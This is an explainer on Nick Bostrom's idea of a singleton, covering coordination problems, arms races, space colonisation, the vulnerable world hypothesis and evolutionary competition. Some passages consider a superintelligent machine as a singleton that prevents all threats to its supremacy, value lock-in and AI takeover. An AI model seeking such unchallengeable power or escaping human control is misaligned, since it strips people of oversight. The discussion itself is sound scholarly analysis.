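# Singletons: how a single world order could solve coordination problems, check evolutionary competition and fix the long-run future

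## What is a singleton?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. Writers in philosophy and the study of humanity's long-term future use the idea to ask whether a world of many independent powers can avoid certain very large failures. The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, which has several independent powers and none above them. The world has been multipolar throughout recorded history.

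The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In 2002 he published some informal remarks, which he wrote up in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note that appeared in the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* in 2006.

### The definition

In Bostrom's definition, a singleton has two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency that could raise a tax but chooses not to still has the power to do so, so the definition does not specify how much a singleton actually governs. Nor does it specify whether the singleton is good, bad or neutral. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, in *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of the online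 forum LessWrong, add that a singleton need not support a civilisation at all and might obliterate the one it took over. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is a separate claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton.

No institution has come close to meeting these conditions. Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, but neither could tax the citizens of its member states or stop a great power from going to war. Preventing "any threats" is also a high bar, since every known state has been open to conquest or revolution. Bostrom does not specify how reliable the prevention would have to be.

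Whether something counts as a singleton depends on which other societies are within reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government ruling the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. It would lack the two powers a singleton needs, because an independent colony could build weapons or send out settlers under its own rules, and the government on Earth would have no authority over it. Their relationship would be much like that between two states today. A world government might therefore qualify while everyone lives on one planet but lose that status, with no change to its constitution, once settlements beyond its control grew strong enough to matter.

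### Kinds of singleton

A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom says it could also be a friendly superintelligent machine, one with benign aims and an intellect far beyond the human level, provided that nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. He also mentions a "transcending upload". An upload is a human mind emulated on a computer from a scan of the brain, and it transcends when enhancement makes it superintelligent. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) describes how that might happen. The upload runs faster or gains hardware, uses its improved mind to design a further improvement, and repeats the process. If this happens suddenly, the upload ends up far ahead of a population still at a roughly human level.

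Two further cases have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might converge on fundamentally the same values. The shared values and everyone who holds them would then make up the single agency.

The other is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose followers of a code must treat one another better than outsiders. An outsider loses little while the code has few followers, but loses more as it spreads, because more potential partners favour followers. Eventually even someone who doesn't care about the code is better off joining. Bostrom adds that enough agents must accept the code at the start, that monitoring and enforcement must be feasible, and that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, which a universal rule of politeness would not do.

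These last cases stretch the word "agency", since no person or body in them makes the decisions, but Bostrom says he intends the word broadly. Pablo, who created the entry on singletons for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, requires that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent". This test of behaviour admits convergence and moral codes, but leaves it somewhat vague how coherent humanity must be. It is also harder to see how a convergence of values alone would provide the first of Bostrom's powers. A republic has courts and police to deal with people who reject its authority, whereas a world held together by agreement would have to rely on its members to notice a defector and act together.

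A singleton can be internally diverse. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, where an enormous variety of people pursue their own goals, and he allows that the inhabitants or their elected representatives might set the singleton's goals. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton could enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and stay almost undetectable in daily life. It might also increase the diversity of its population if that served its ends. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a habit of expanding their own powers. Some possible singletons would have these faults, but others might not.

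World government in the ordinary sense is one type of singleton among many. Bostrom argues that all the types can solve global coordination problems. He groups such different arrangements under one name because he thinks that intelligent species with this ability may in the long run develop very differently from species without it.

### Coordination problems

In a coordination problem, each party acts in its own interest, and the result is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. (Game theorists often use the term more narrowly, for cases such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, where everyone gains by matching the others.) The standard example is an arms race between two states, A and B. Each state either arms or restrains itself, and the numbers give the value of the outcome to A and then to B.

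| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains itself, state A gets 3 points from restraint and 4 from arming. If B arms, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from arming. B faces the same payoffs. A state that arms therefore gains one point and takes three from the other, whatever the other does. So both arm and end with 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had shown restraint.

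This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game named after a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), revised in 2025, gives the general form as T > R > P > S. T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for cooperating together, P the punishment when both defect, and S the payoff to a lone cooperator. In the arms race these are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way, and neither state has to be malicious or mistaken about the other. A promise of restraint does not help by itself, because a state that expects the other to keep its promise does best by breaking its own.

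Repeating the game can change the result. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, and the players did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, noted that in a game with no fixed end, cooperation can hold if each player threatens to defect for ever after a single betrayal. Let *d* be the probability of a further round. In the arms race, always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total and betraying the other side is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so the threat is enough whenever *d* is at least one third. This condition is not demanding, so independent powers can solve some coordination problems by themselves. The threat fails where one round may be the last, as when the state that arms can conquer the other before it retaliates.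 Bostrom claims only that certain problems "may be unsolvable" while there are many independent agencies at the top level.

The table also shows why shared values could substitute for a government. Suppose both states cared only about their combined payoff. Each would then value mutual restraint at 6, one-sided arming at 4 and mutual arming at 2, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the other did. This works only if both states want the same outcome. Two states that each prize their own supremacy want different outcomes, so they still face the original payoffs.

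### Selection and the fitness function

Selection is the process by which types that copy themselves or grow faster come to make up a larger share of a population. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals vary, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and these differences in fitness pass from parents to offspring. While all three hold, the population will change. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited formulation and finds that the others share its core of variation, heredity and differences in fitness.

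The principles do not mention genes, and Lewontin points out that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will undergo selection if one divides faster, since its share of the total rises even though it takes nothing from the other.

The conditions can therefore hold for firms. Firms differ in how they hire, price and invest. Their practices are inherited, in that they persist from year to year and spread to new branches and to imitators, and some firms grow faster than others. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One grows by 5 per cent a year, and the other, which spends part of its profit on things its staff value for their own sake, grows by 4 per cent. The faster firm is 2.6 times as large after a century and about 120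 times as large after five centuries. By then the slower firm makes up less than 1 per cent of their combined size, even though it has never shrunk.

States fit the three conditions less neatly, because they are few and seldom produce anything like offspring. But they differ in their institutions, pass them on to later generations and impose them on conquered territory, and their neighbours copy them. States also gain population and wealth at different rates. Meeting the three conditions shows only that selection can act on firms or states, not that it is strong. Lewontin remarked in 1970 that biologists widely accepted selection on units other than the individual organism with almost no direct evidence for it. In a given century, deliberate choice or accident may matter more than selection.

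The fitness function is the rule, set by nature and by institutions, that determines how fast each type spreads. Lewontin describes an experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let strands of RNA copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. A mutant strand appeared that could resist a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original strand every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute. If raw material never ran short, the ratio of mutant to original strands would grow more than 40,000-fold in an hour with the inhibitor and stay the same without it. A law or a tax could similarly alter the relative growth of firms by changing the conditions they face, and Bostrom suggests that a singleton could deliberately reshape the fitness function for an entire population.

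### Lock-in

A lock-in is an event after which far fewer outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the long-run future. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions on LessWrong, includes one from the physicist Jess Riedel that uses Bostrom's term. Riedel considers a singleton formed by an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) and calls its values locked in if they do not change over time.

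A singleton can have supreme power without stable values. A world republic whose citizens kept changing their minds could rule for ever but lock in little besides its own existence. Lock-in can also happen in a multipolar world, which has no singleton. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom allows that some static social equilibrium other than a world government might permanently halt progress. He also warns that an evolutionary process or a race to colonise space could be difficult or impossible to stop once it has begun.

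### The argument in outline

An appendix to *Existential Risks* contains an early version of Bostrom's case for a singleton, in eleven steps that he offers as "a suggestive narrative" and not as a rigorous proof. It starts from the possibility that the activities people value are not the ones that make an agent grow fastest. Agents that spend resources on valued but unproductive activities would then grow more slowly than agents that do not. Given enough time, competition may destroy much of what people care about without anyone intending it.

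A society could protect the losing type, for instance by taxing its competitors. But this protection slows growth, so the society falls behind any independent society that does not provide it. The protection can last only if no such society remains. Bostrom infers that the only way to avoid the loss may be to have one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. This is the most vulnerable step in the argument, because a single workable arrangement among independent powers would defeat it.

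An agency that could keep such a rule in force everywhere would have to be able to defeat every challenge to its authority, so it may never lose power. Bostrom accepts this consequence, writing that a singleton, once formed, might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges from arising. These technologies would help a bad singleton stay in power as much as a good one.

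## Which coordination problems could a singleton solve, and by what means?

Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve but many independent powers might not: arms races, a race to settle space, the seizure of power or resources by whoever first gains a decisive technological lead, and harmful evolutionary paths. The last depends on a separate argument about what competition selects for. In the other three, someone could gain by breaking an arrangement that all the parties might have accepted beforehand, and a singleton could remove that gain.

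### Enforcement in an arms race

In the arms race between states A and B, each state gains one point by arming, whatever the other does. Suppose an authority above both takes two points from any state that arms.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If B restrains itself, A now gets 3 points from restraint and 2 from arming. If B arms, A gets 0 from restraint and −1 from arming. Restraint is the better choice either way, and any penalty larger than 1 point would have the same effect if it were sure to be imposed. Each state ends with 3 points instead of 1, and the authority never has to collect the penalty because nobody arms.

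This works only if the authority can detect arming. If it discovers a secret weapons programme with probability *q* and then imposes a penalty *f*, the state expects to lose *qf*, which has to exceed 1. The penalty must therefore be above 2 if the authority discovers half of all programmes, and above 10 if it discovers a tenth of them. A state cannot lose more than everything it has, so once the penalty reaches that limit, only better detection will help.

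The states must also believe that the authority will punish an offender even when doing so requires large sacrifices. If the offender could fight back with its new weapons, the authority might choose not to punish it, and a state that foresees this will arm. The authority therefore has to act before the weapons are ready or be strong enough to win afterwards. States must also be unable to escape punishment by withdrawing from the arrangement or moving their factories to a colony beyond the authority's reach. An agency that met these conditions for the most powerful weapons would come close to being a singleton, because no member could build up the means to overthrow it.

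### Why rivals cannot simply promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon shows why states may need an outside enforcer even when they understand each other perfectly. War is costly, so two rational states should both prefer some peaceful settlement to fighting. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 1, each is equally likely to win a war, and fighting would cost each 0.15. Each can expect 0.35 from fighting, so both do better by splitting the territory equally. The lack of an authority to stop them from going to war does not by itself explain why they would fail to agree on the split.

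One of Fearon's explanations is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a bargain to war but cannot reach it because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it. He imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather both lived in peace than face a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game would not help, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

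States face the same problem when attacking first greatly improves the chance of victory. Let A's chance of winning be *p*<sub>f</sub> if it strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if it strikes second. Let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two states' losses from war, measured as shares of the territory's value, and let *x* be the share of the territory that A gets in a settlement. A prefers peace if *x* > *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers peace if *x* < *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. When *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> is larger than *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, no value of *x* meets both conditions. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins 70 per cent of the time and that each state's loss from war is 0.15. A surprise attack is then worth 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, so an equal split will not hold, even though both states would prefer it to a war that neither started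 by surprise. A certain penalty of more than 0.05 for attacking would make it hold.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been so extreme. In July 1914 European leaders apparently believed that striking first mattered a great deal, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would keep, which makes other disputes harder to resolve peacefully.

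He considers preventive war more common and more important. In a preventive war, a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

A small example shows how the commitment problem can cause a war. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year for three years, a war costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps everything from then on. State A has an even chance of winning in the first year and an 80 per cent chance after that. If B fights at once, it can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4. If B waits, A can later reduce B's share to what B could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Even if A gives up the whole first year's yield to buy peace, B gets only 1.3, so B attacks. An equal split every year would have given each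 state 1.5. A would promise this split in the first year, but it could break its word and take 1.7 instead of 1 over the last two years. An enforcer that could impose a penalty larger than 0.7 would make A's promise believable, and A would benefit too.

### A race to settle space

Bostrom's second problem is a race between colonists that would "burn up our cosmic commons", the resources of space to which no one yet holds enforced rights. He takes the idea from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which the economist Robin Hanson asked what a wave of interstellar colonisation would look like after spreading for a very long time.

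In Hanson's model, space is nearly empty except for "oases" such as stars. A colonising craft, which he calls a seed, lands at an oasis and grows a colony, which then launches more seeds. Colonists choose which oases to land at, how long to grow before launching, how fast and far the seeds fly, and how much to harden them against damage in flight. If a colony launches *N* seeds and must launch *A* for one to survive the journey, it founds *N*/*A* new colonies on average, as long as free oases are easy to find.

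A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, but they set out later. Suppose a colony starts with the resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years, one seed in a thousand survives, and each flight takes a century. A colony that launches after 100 years sends about a thousand seeds and founds one new colony, while one that waits 200 years sends about a million and founds a thousand. The patient lineage becomes far more numerous, but it advances one hop every 300 years, while the hasty lineage advances one every 200. The hasty lineage holds the frontier because it reaches empty oases first, and whoever lands first at an oasis keeps it.

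Hanson derives the general result by finding the strategy that covers the most distance per unit of time without letting *N*/*A* fall below 1. At a stable frontier *N*/*A* equals 1, because if each colony founded more than one successor, some colonists could pull ahead by launching a little sooner or flying a little further and accepting fewer survivors. Selection at the frontier therefore favours using any spare growth to gain speed. It also strongly favours hardening the seeds. If the risk of loss is constant along the route, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million that are twice as penetrating.

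This wastes resources in two ways. Colonists turn the material that supports rapid growth into seeds, nearly all of which perish in flight, and they leave behind anything that grows too slowly to help them keep up. Those who fall behind the frontier keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after it instead of building lasting civilisations or taking on slow projects such as collecting most of a star's light. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, so much of the commons would survive but few people would remain to use it.

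These results hold only if colonists' values vary or mutate enough for selection to act on them, and colonies are free to act on their values. The wave must also travel for long enough, after technology has stopped improving, through empty oases where nobody enforces property rights. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, objects that Hanson's colonists make short hops over many generations, which gives selection a long time to work. If settlers instead launched directly towards distant targets, they would use limited resources and go through few generations. The study accepts that competition within such a civilisation might still change its strategy.

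Bostrom cites Hanson's model as a prediction of what would happen without a singleton, but this goes beyond what Hanson showed. Hanson assumed that colonies do not coordinate, and left property rights and other forms of coordination to future research. He did consider partial coordination in a March 1998 email, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998). He argued that even if colonists coordinated within regions, those in each region would fear falling too far behind their neighbours, so the pressure for maximum speed would remain. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that this pressure would apply only at the borders and might leave regions' interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay untouched for long, but conceded that someone would have to work out a model. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour in space depends on how strongly they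 coordinate during a crucial era.

A singleton would have trouble policing the frontier. If a seed left without permission at 90 per cent of the speed of light and a police craft followed ten years later at 99 per cent, the craft would take a century to catch it, 99 light years away. The seed might have reached its oasis long before then. A singleton would therefore have to act before departure, by controlling who may launch or by making sure the settlers would respect its rules once they were out of reach.

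### Seizing a decisive lead

The third problem on Bostrom's list is extreme inequality. A single state, an elite group or even one person might gain a decisive technological advantage, for example through superintelligence or advanced molecular nanotechnology (building things with atomic precision). Whoever gained this advantage could use it to harm the rest of humanity or take enormous amounts of resources.

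This differs from an arms race because the winner has no reason to regret the outcome. It is a coordination problem only beforehand, while nobody knows who will win. Suppose ten contenders each have one chance in ten of taking everything. Most would probably prefer a guaranteed tenth to a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of leaving them at someone else's mercy, so they could agree to share the benefits. But after the breakthrough, the winner would do better by breaking the agreement, and nobody would be strong enough to stop it. A rising state's promise fails for the same reason, but the shift in power here is much larger.

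An enforcer would therefore have to exist before anyone gained the lead. Bostrom notes that the winner might form a singleton, but that one created in advance could distribute the benefits more equitably. A contender sure of winning would have little reason to help create one in advance, so the argument for sharing weakens as it becomes clearer who is likely to win.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

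In 2019 Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* extended the argument from states to individuals. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck.

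Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A government could have tried to suppress the discovery, but scientists elsewhere would have repeated it. It could have tried to confiscate the materials, but they were everywhere. Sooner or later a few people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

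His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, a set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. The semi-anarchic default condition, which is the present state of the world, has three features:

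- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

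| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few destructive people can cause it | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to use a devastating capability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
| 2b | A great many actors gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | Global warming several times more severe than the real one |
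| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that people overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Penalties do little against the apocalyptic residual, because its members will act even if they are certain to be caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which means over 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. Changing attitudes would not help much either. Halving the residual would still leave thousands of people, which is too many if a single person with a pathogen can kill billions. Since nobody knows how destructive a new technology might be, Bostrom estimates that such a cut would reduce the total risk of this type by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

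Bostrom concludes that states would need to intercept attacks while people were still preparing them. As an example of how they could do this, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output.

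A nuclear first strike would be launched by a state, so surveillance inside each country would not prevent it. Such surveillance might even make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have relied on modern governments' power to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens. Bostrom's remedy is an institution that can forbid all states to use nuclear weapons and inspect them as closely as necessary. The same institution could deal with a race to build superintelligent machines, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a rival who accepts greater risks.

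Some dangers would require both remedies. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country could endanger all the others by refusing to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, so someone would have to be able to overrule it.

One objection is that humanity could avoid dangerous technologies instead. Bostrom replies that a general halt would require inventive activity to stop almost everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and ruinous. He does favour delaying particular technologies, such as cheaper ways of enriching uranium, and speeding up protective ones. But where defence remains harder than attack, these measures only delay the danger.

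Bostrom argues that waiting for a specific danger to appear may leave no time to act. A laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to kill millions with it the next, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. International agreement can take decades even when everyone sees the danger. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. This supports his view that rivals are slow to agree, but the superpowers also survived for decades without solving the problem.

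A despot could turn the surveillance system against the population, and oppressive policing might radicalise people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual it was meant to contain. Bostrom suggests building the system in advance but leaving it mostly unused, and requiring several independent parties to approve its operation. He accepts that this might still make oppression more likely, but says the risk might be worth taking. That depends heavily on how probable a black ball is, and he gives no estimate.

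The hypothesis also supports something narrower than a singleton, which would need the power to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation but not general control over taxation or territory. Bostrom says this power might come from strong multilateral institutions, or from one superpower dominant enough to impose an emergency plan on everyone else. But a body that could inspect any laboratory and disarm any state would already hold most of the power a singleton needs.

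### Problems that do not need a singleton

Many coordination problems disappear once the parties share the right information or adopt a common standard. An announcement is enough to settle which side of the road to drive on. Some apparent military dilemmas are similar, such as when two states each want to attack only if they expect the other to attack. Fearon thinks that if coordination were their only problem, they could easily solve it by communicating, and he finds it far-fetched that they would fail to do so.

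Communication is harder when a party gains by lying. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to succeed. An inspector trusted by both sides could perhaps have vouched for the strength of the Japanese army without revealing the plan. Such an inspector would need access and a reputation for honesty, but would not need to rule either country.

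The argument for a singleton does not cover pure accidents. In Bostrom's type-0 cases, decision-makers would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they do not know about the danger. A singleton could make the same mistake. Better science would help, as would more caution before an irreversible experiment.

The distinction can be less clear when the parties are also racing. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life on Earth, and that another ten years of study would have settled the question. The Americans would have wanted to wait, but they might well have tested their bomb anyway for fear that Germany was building one and would not stop. Each side would have needed assurance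 that the other was waiting, as well as more information.

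## Would competition among advanced agents remove what people value?

The fourth problem on Bostrom's list, harmful evolutionary paths, could arise even if all agents kept the peace, respected one another's property and broke no agreements. The types that grow fastest would still come to make up most of the population, and *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that those types might lack nearly everything people now value in life.

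### The Panglossian view

Bostrom argues against what he calls the "Panglossian view", named after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution's record is good evidence that it will keep leading in desirable directions, whether it is biological, cultural or technological. Life on Earth began without minds and later evolved consciousness, language and reason. In the past few centuries, culture and technology have given billions of people longer and richer lives.

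Bostrom objects that past progress may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone able to wonder about this would still live on one of the remaining planets and look back on a long run of success, just as they would if life succeeded nearly everywhere. We therefore cannot tell which is true from our ancestors' survival alone, though Bostrom allows that we might be able to by studying evolutionary history in detail.

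He puts more weight on the objection that a trend can end even if everything up to now was nearly inevitable. In a 2025 interview on the podcast ForeCast, *Consciousness and Competition*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this with a story about fish. A small fish creates a bigger fish, which eats it. The bigger fish can be glad that the process got that far, but it would be foolish to create an even bigger one.

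Bostrom thinks there is no strong reason for or against assuming that unguided evolution would lead to a bad future, and he wants people to be agnostic about it. His scenarios only have to be plausible enough to justify agnosticism.

### Outsourced minds and endless work

One scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins with uploads that make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience advances until engineers can separate a mind's abilities into modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they can work with more partners, so standards spread. An upload then finds it cheaper to rent time on an arithmetic module than to keep its own. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to examine its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, as people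 today grow vegetables or knit cardigans for pleasure. But they are less efficient, and over time the outsourcers outcompete them.

The result could be an immensely productive economy of modules and large complexes of modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom compares the complexes with corporations and states, which most people value only for what they do for human beings. A society that contained nothing else would in a sense be uninhabited, because there would be nobody to benefit from the wealth. He would not object if conscious machines had replaced biological humans, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

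The scenario fails if minds of roughly human size are the most efficient unit. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module shaped to fit it, and both might have to fit the same executive module. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no compelling reason to count on it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains that cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of information.

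He also points to the economics of the firm as relevant. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms employ people when they could buy every service on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing on a contract. A mind might keep an ability in-house for the same reason, but nobody knows how large these costs would be for modules that anyone could copy and inspect.

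In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", future beings are still conscious but no longer enjoy life. People joke, dance, fall in love, play games and make friends because evolution gave them a taste for such things when they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In future, the fittest way of life might be non-stop repetitive work aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. The workers' lives would contain very little of what makes a life good.

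### Why present conditions may not last

People don't live like this now, and Bostrom thinks one reason is that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their evolved desires no longer match their circumstances. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Few men do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and an inclination to look after children, not an abstract desire for offspring. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support.

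If technology and society stayed as they are, selection would begin to close this gap. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control, and culture could change faster than genes. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average. He also cites a finding that women with a university education had 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Selection could act on these differences, but they do not show that it will prevail, since children often abandon their parents' habits and beliefs.

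The disequilibrium also helps to explain modern wealth. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Thomas Malthus, an economist writing around 1800, argued that higher wages would lead workers to raise more surviving children, which would drive wages down again. Bostrom argues that incomes have risen over the last two centuries, apparently refuting Malthus, only because people want few children and human reproduction is slow. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes around fifteen years to mature.

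Uploads would not have to wait for their offspring to grow up, because a copy is an adult from the start. Bostrom thinks an upload population might double in days or less. If it doubled every week, a single upload would have about 4.5 quadrillion copies after a year. No economy could keep up with that, and a welfare programme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Without limits on reproduction, average income would fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves often. This would happen even if most uploads declined to multiply, because the few who were willing would soon outnumber the rest.

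Settling space would not help for long. Even if a civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it occupied would grow only with the cube of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. Between the 1,000th and 2,000th years of the expansion, the volume would become eight times as large, while a population growing by 1 per cent a year would become more than 20,000 times as large.

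### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. He distinguishes two ways rivals might outcompete them. The rivals might gradually take over the eudaemonic agents' resources until those agents died out. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but as an ever smaller share of the population with an ever smaller share of its wealth.

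Like the slower of the two firms described earlier, eudaemonic agents could grow richer while their share of wealth shrinks, even if they start with nearly all of it. Suppose they start with 99 per cent of all wealth and their wealth grows at a continuous rate of 4 per cent a year. Their rivals start with 1 per cent, and their wealth grows at 5 per cent. After *t* years, the rivals have *e*<sup>0.01*t*</sup>/99 times as much wealth as the eudaemonic agents. The two sides are equal when *e*<sup>0.01*t*</sup> = 99, after 100 × ln 99, or about 460, years. The eudaemonic share falls to 1 per cent when the rivals have 99 times as much wealth, after about 919 years.

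| Year | Eudaemonic share of wealth | Eudaemonic wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 230 | 91% | about 9,900 times |
| 460 | 50% | about 98 million times |
| 919 | 1% | about 9 quadrillion times |

Bostrom would call the last row a disaster, because the rivals have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported far more good lives. Someone who cares about the absolute number of good lives might be less upset, since that number could have grown enormously. Bostrom accepts that non-eudaemonic agents could do more good than harm if they increased the total resources available, as property-owning robots without consciousness might.

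The calculation also assumes that growth can continue for nine centuries, which is hard to believe when it multiplies wealth by quadrillions. Suppose total wealth stopped growing in year 230. If property was perfectly secure, the eudaemonic agents could keep their 91 per cent for ever. But if the rivals could still take or buy resources from them fast enough to maintain a one-point advantage, the eudaemonic agents' share would keep falling as before. Because total wealth was fixed, they would also become poorer in absolute terms, and could eventually come close to extinction.

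### Did anyone choose farming?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors leads the world to develop in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He compares it with what the dominant actors would have chosen if they could have set the world's course before the competition began. A compromise between their visions still counts as a choice, even if nobody is fully satisfied. So does competition that people set up on purpose, as when firms compete for customers under laws meant to encourage it.

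An evolutionary future need not be bad under this definition. It also differs from a takeover by AI systems with bad goals, because in a takeover some agent gets the future it wants. Assadi discusses takeover separately in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*.

Assadi's main historical example is agriculture. Farming produces more food per area than hunting and gathering, so it could support more people. When growing populations came into conflict over land, farmers tended to win. If farming supported ten adults on land that would feed one hunter-gatherer, for instance, the farmers could win even if each was a much worse fighter. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture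 "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it for humanity.

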